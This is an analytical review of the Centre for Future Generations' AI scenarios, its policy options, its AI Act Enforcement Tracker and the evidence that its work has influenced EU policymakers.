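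CFG says it consulted 20 experts and excluded people working in industry. Its published list has 18 names, including three of its own senior fellows. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought is the only person listed with a stated link to Open Philanthropy, and CFG describes him as having previously worked there. The Open Philanthropy input that CFG mentioned on Manifund may therefore have come from someone who had already left.

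CFG did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. It added graphs of computing power and research automation, but based the numbers on the stories. For example, it assumed that the computing power used for the largest training run would grow 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Takeoff, with growth slowing over time. The graphs make the scenarios easier to compare but are not evidence for them. The lack of probabilities also means that a scenario remains in the set after events contradict it. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, which has not happened.

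### From American dominance to "Silicon blackmail"

*The future of AI*, the online version of CFG's scenarios, includes Big AI, in which CFG assumes that AI agents become very useful but still need supervision. Leadership depends on computing power, and the US controls the supply of advanced chips. Training costs keep newcomers out, while legal and commercial pressure restricts open models. Europe's planned gigafactories fall behind because member states disagree about where to build them and permits come slowly.

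During 2026, people use open models to make deepfakes of the US president and key allies. Washington starts drafting restrictions. The leading American open-source company, under pressure from investors, stops releasing its best models.

The darker ending, "Silicon blackmail", begins with a presidential order in early 2027 that bars cloud providers from hosting training runs for open-weight models above 10^26 operations, including outside the US. Washington threatens tighter chip export controls to enforce it. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties under the AI Act and other digital laws. Two of the five dominant American companies suspend their European operations, while the other three lobby for weaker rules and hint that they may leave too. The Commission refuses to give in. Within weeks, American companies begin to pause their services, and Europe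 struggles to keep essential digital services running.

Europe does much better in the other ending, "The agent economy". A fictional European company trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster, and the first gigafactory is nearly complete. American lobbying in Brussels fails, and only one of the five companies leaves.

The endings imply that the EU can enforce its laws against foreign companies only if Europeans can manage without those companies. This is plausible, and it helps CFG's case for a CERN for AI. But comparing the endings does not test the idea, because the American restrictions are also broader in "Silicon blackmail". CFG also does not explain how Europe overcomes the disputes and delays that held back its gigafactories earlier in the story.

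### Twenty policy options

*AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, looks for policies worth having in all five scenarios. The team started with more than forty options, mostly from research that CFG had written or co-written. Seven CFG staff members independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty. They also judged how it would perform in each scenario, and said how confident they were in recommending it and whether it belonged in their top ten.

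CFG published twenty of the options and rated six "very urgent". These are a unified EU capital market, hiring AI experts into government at near-industry pay, zones with fast permits for data centres, AI-powered cyberdefence, research into protecting models against misuse, and basic safety research. The report's conclusion gives a slightly different list of measures that cannot wait. This list adds simpler digital regulation and a stronger position in semiconductors, which CFG had scored as less urgent, and omits government hiring and research on misuse.

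One option is to promote the code of practice for general-purpose AI models as a global safety baseline. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on such models. CFG wants the Commission to use the code's safety and security chapter as the starting point for talks with countries such as the US, the UK and Japan. Companies that followed the code could satisfy those countries' rules too. The option scored 2 for urgency, 3 for tractability and 1 for difficulty, so CFG considers it politically easy and fairly simple to carry out. In support, CFG notes that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others have signed the code, though its list does not include Meta.

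CFG judged this option critical in Big AI and Diplomacy and valuable in Arms Race and Plateau. In Takeoff, it would provide a foundation but might need stricter rules on top. For Big AI, CFG argued that common compliance rules would prevent companies from locking in their customers. This does not address the danger in "Silicon blackmail", one of the scenario's two endings, where Europe has no good replacement for a few American suppliers. A voluntary code would not create a replacement, and companies that threaten to leave the market could just as easily abandon the code. CFG nevertheless gave a single verdict for both endings. For Arms Race, it said the code would preserve minimum standards despite competition, but did not explain why companies would keep to it when their governments wanted speed.

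A test like this can show which future a policy depends on. CFG found, for example, that research into protecting open models matters most where such models spread widely, and less in Big AI, where restrictions already limit them. The test cannot show whether a policy would work, what it would cost, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. CFG acknowledges that the scores rest on judgement and are "indicative rather than precise". It did not publish the rejected options or each evaluator's scores, so readers cannot tell how demanding the test was or how much the seven evaluators disagreed.

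CFG also scored each option separately, although it warns against choosing only some of them because "missing components undermine the whole". If that is right, a good score for one option is weak evidence of what would happen if governments adopted it without the others.

CFG's scenarios are also less suited to testing policies, because they already include many government decisions and their results. In Big AI, for instance, European investment in computing succeeds in one ending and falls short in the other, so the outcome is set before anyone tests the policy. The UK's Government Office for Science leaves policy interventions out of the scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* so that officials can use them to test policies.

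In the report, CFG also lowers its ambitions for a CERN for AI, one of the twenty options. CFG now considers Europe unlikely to build systems that can compete with those of the best-funded American and Chinese laboratories. It still wants a large laboratory, but puts more weight on independent research into how frontier models work and how to make them trustworthy.

Some of the policy options came from *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote with researchers from RAND Europe and several universities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and could greatly change the balance of economic and military power. They also think Europe lacks an adequate strategy for AGI.

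Their main recommendation, according to RAND's summary of the report, is for the Commission president to order an "AGI Preparedness Report". It would examine, among other things, how Europe could benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign. Whether the president orders one is an unusually clear test of influence. CFG's annual report, published in July 2026, mentions the AGI work but does not claim that she has ordered the preparedness report.

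### CFG and the AI Act

A short search found no CFG submission on the AI Act and no comments on drafts of the code of practice. It found responses to other EU consultations, including one on AI in science and CFG's *Response to the European Democracy Shield*, which concerns threats to democracy such as disinformation. CFG's website has a fuller list of its consultation responses, so a submission on the Act may exist, but CFG's policy plan does not include one among its main activities for 2025. The AI section of its annual report mentions the Act only once, as one of the laws in CFG's Enforcement Tracker, and gives much more space to CERN for AI.

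The tracker is a public database of action by EU and national authorities against the largest technology companies. CFG, under its old name, announced the project behind the tracker in *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation*. Each entry gives the company, the regulator, the law, the alleged violation and whether the matter is still open. Users can separate court cases and formal proceedings from informal steps such as requests for information. According to CFG's *Enforcement initiative* page, the latest update was on 15 September 2026.

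At first, the AI Act made up very little of this data. In spring 2025, CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 86 actions under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and only 20 under three other laws combined: the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the Digital Markets Act (a competition law for the largest platforms).

It is unclear how well the tracker now covers the AI Act. The *Enforcement Tracker* front page lists the Act among the laws covered, but the *Methodology* limits the current scope to the other three and states that the Act will be added once enforcement begins. The methodology may be out of date. A more serious limitation is that the tracker covers only very large platforms and search engines, and "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. Many of the AI Act's duties fall on companies that develop models. Some of these, such as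 Mistral, do not run such a platform, so action against them would fall outside the tracker's stated scope.

In its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, CFG said the tracker logs "every public enforcement action" under the AI Act and measures the gap between how much autonomy the law allows an AI system and how much it has in practice. None of the fields described in the methodology measures autonomy. The tracker is a useful record of what regulators have done, but it cannot show how independently AI systems operate.

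CFG's most detailed criticism of the Act, in its *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), focuses on the exemption for military and national security uses, which CFG thinks combines two separate problems. Governments led by France wanted to keep control over national security. The EU deferred on military AI to national rules and to international humanitarian law, which has no specific provisions for algorithmic decisions in combat. As a result, a company such as Palantir can supply both security agencies and armed forces without meaningful EU oversight.

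CFG also identifies a gap in the rules on chatbots that encourage self-harm in private conversations. The Digital Services Act can deal with harmful content that spreads through a large platform, while the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models focus on the model itself. CFG suggests the AI Act may be the better place to fix this, but offers no draft amendment. It also concedes that extending the Act to defence or national security is unlikely in the current political climate.

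*AI Preparedness* gives more specific advice. It suggests that the EU consider raising the computing threshold for the Act's strictest model rules, which would exempt some models. It also calls for quarterly expert reviews of the rules and enough resources for the AI Office. CFG's publications differ on the Digital Omnibus, the reform package that included changes to the AI Act. *AI Preparedness* presents it as a way to remove overlapping requirements without weakening protections, while the 2026 spotlight warns that it is reshaping the Act before enforcement is fully under way. The spotlight also reported that Parliament had voted for a ban on non-consensual sexual images, which the Omnibus later added. CFG did not claim to have influenced the vote.

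### Evidence of influence

CFG's best claim to influence from this work is that, according to its annual report, the European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) referenced some of CFG's thinking on how AI could affect labour. The timing is plausible, because the Commission's report came out on 9 September, about two months after the date on the scenarios. But CFG does not quote the passage or say where it appears, and the reference remains unconfirmed.

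CFG had also sent the Commission evidence for that report. Its *Response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* recommended more investment in AI research and promoted CERN for AI. The submission shows that CFG tried to influence the report, but it doesn't show whether CFG succeeded. Even a confirmed citation would show only that Commission staff had found CFG's work worth mentioning, which would not count as a real change in policy by the standard in CFG's 2023 plan.

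There is more evidence of access to officials, but nearly all of it comes from CFG. In its funding pitch on Manifund, CFG wrote that the scenarios had already influenced the thinking of OECD officials, Commission staff and national governments, but gave no names, dates or examples. CFG later reported presenting the scenarios to officials from the Commission, member states and international organisations. These briefings probably took place, but CFG does not identify any decision that followed from them.

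CFG gives more detail about some of its meetings on subjects other than AI policy. It met the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis about biotechnology and briefed officials in seven countries about sunlight-reflecting technology.

Senior Commission officials and members of the European Parliament publish records of their meetings with lobbyists, and CFG's Transparency Register number could help to identify the relevant entries. These records have not been checked, so it is unclear how often CFG met these politicians and officials about AI. The records would be more independent and better evidence of access than CFG's own account, but they could not show whether a meeting changed anyone's mind.

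The endorsements in CFG's annual report are weaker evidence. The report quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, as saying, "No one else is using foresight for digital policymaking". That is too sweeping, because the Commission has published its own strategic foresight reports since 2020. Eva Maydell, the MEP who commented on the CERN for AI blueprint, also praised CFG. CFG selected these quotations, and none describes a policy that its work changed.

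CFG also counted 97 media mentions in 2025 across all its programmes. Only one of the four articles its annual report highlights is about AI, and it concerns the cost of a CERN for AI. The scenarios also received some outside attention, including a short summary, *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025). Such coverage may help CFG reach policymakers, but it is not evidence that they acted on its advice.
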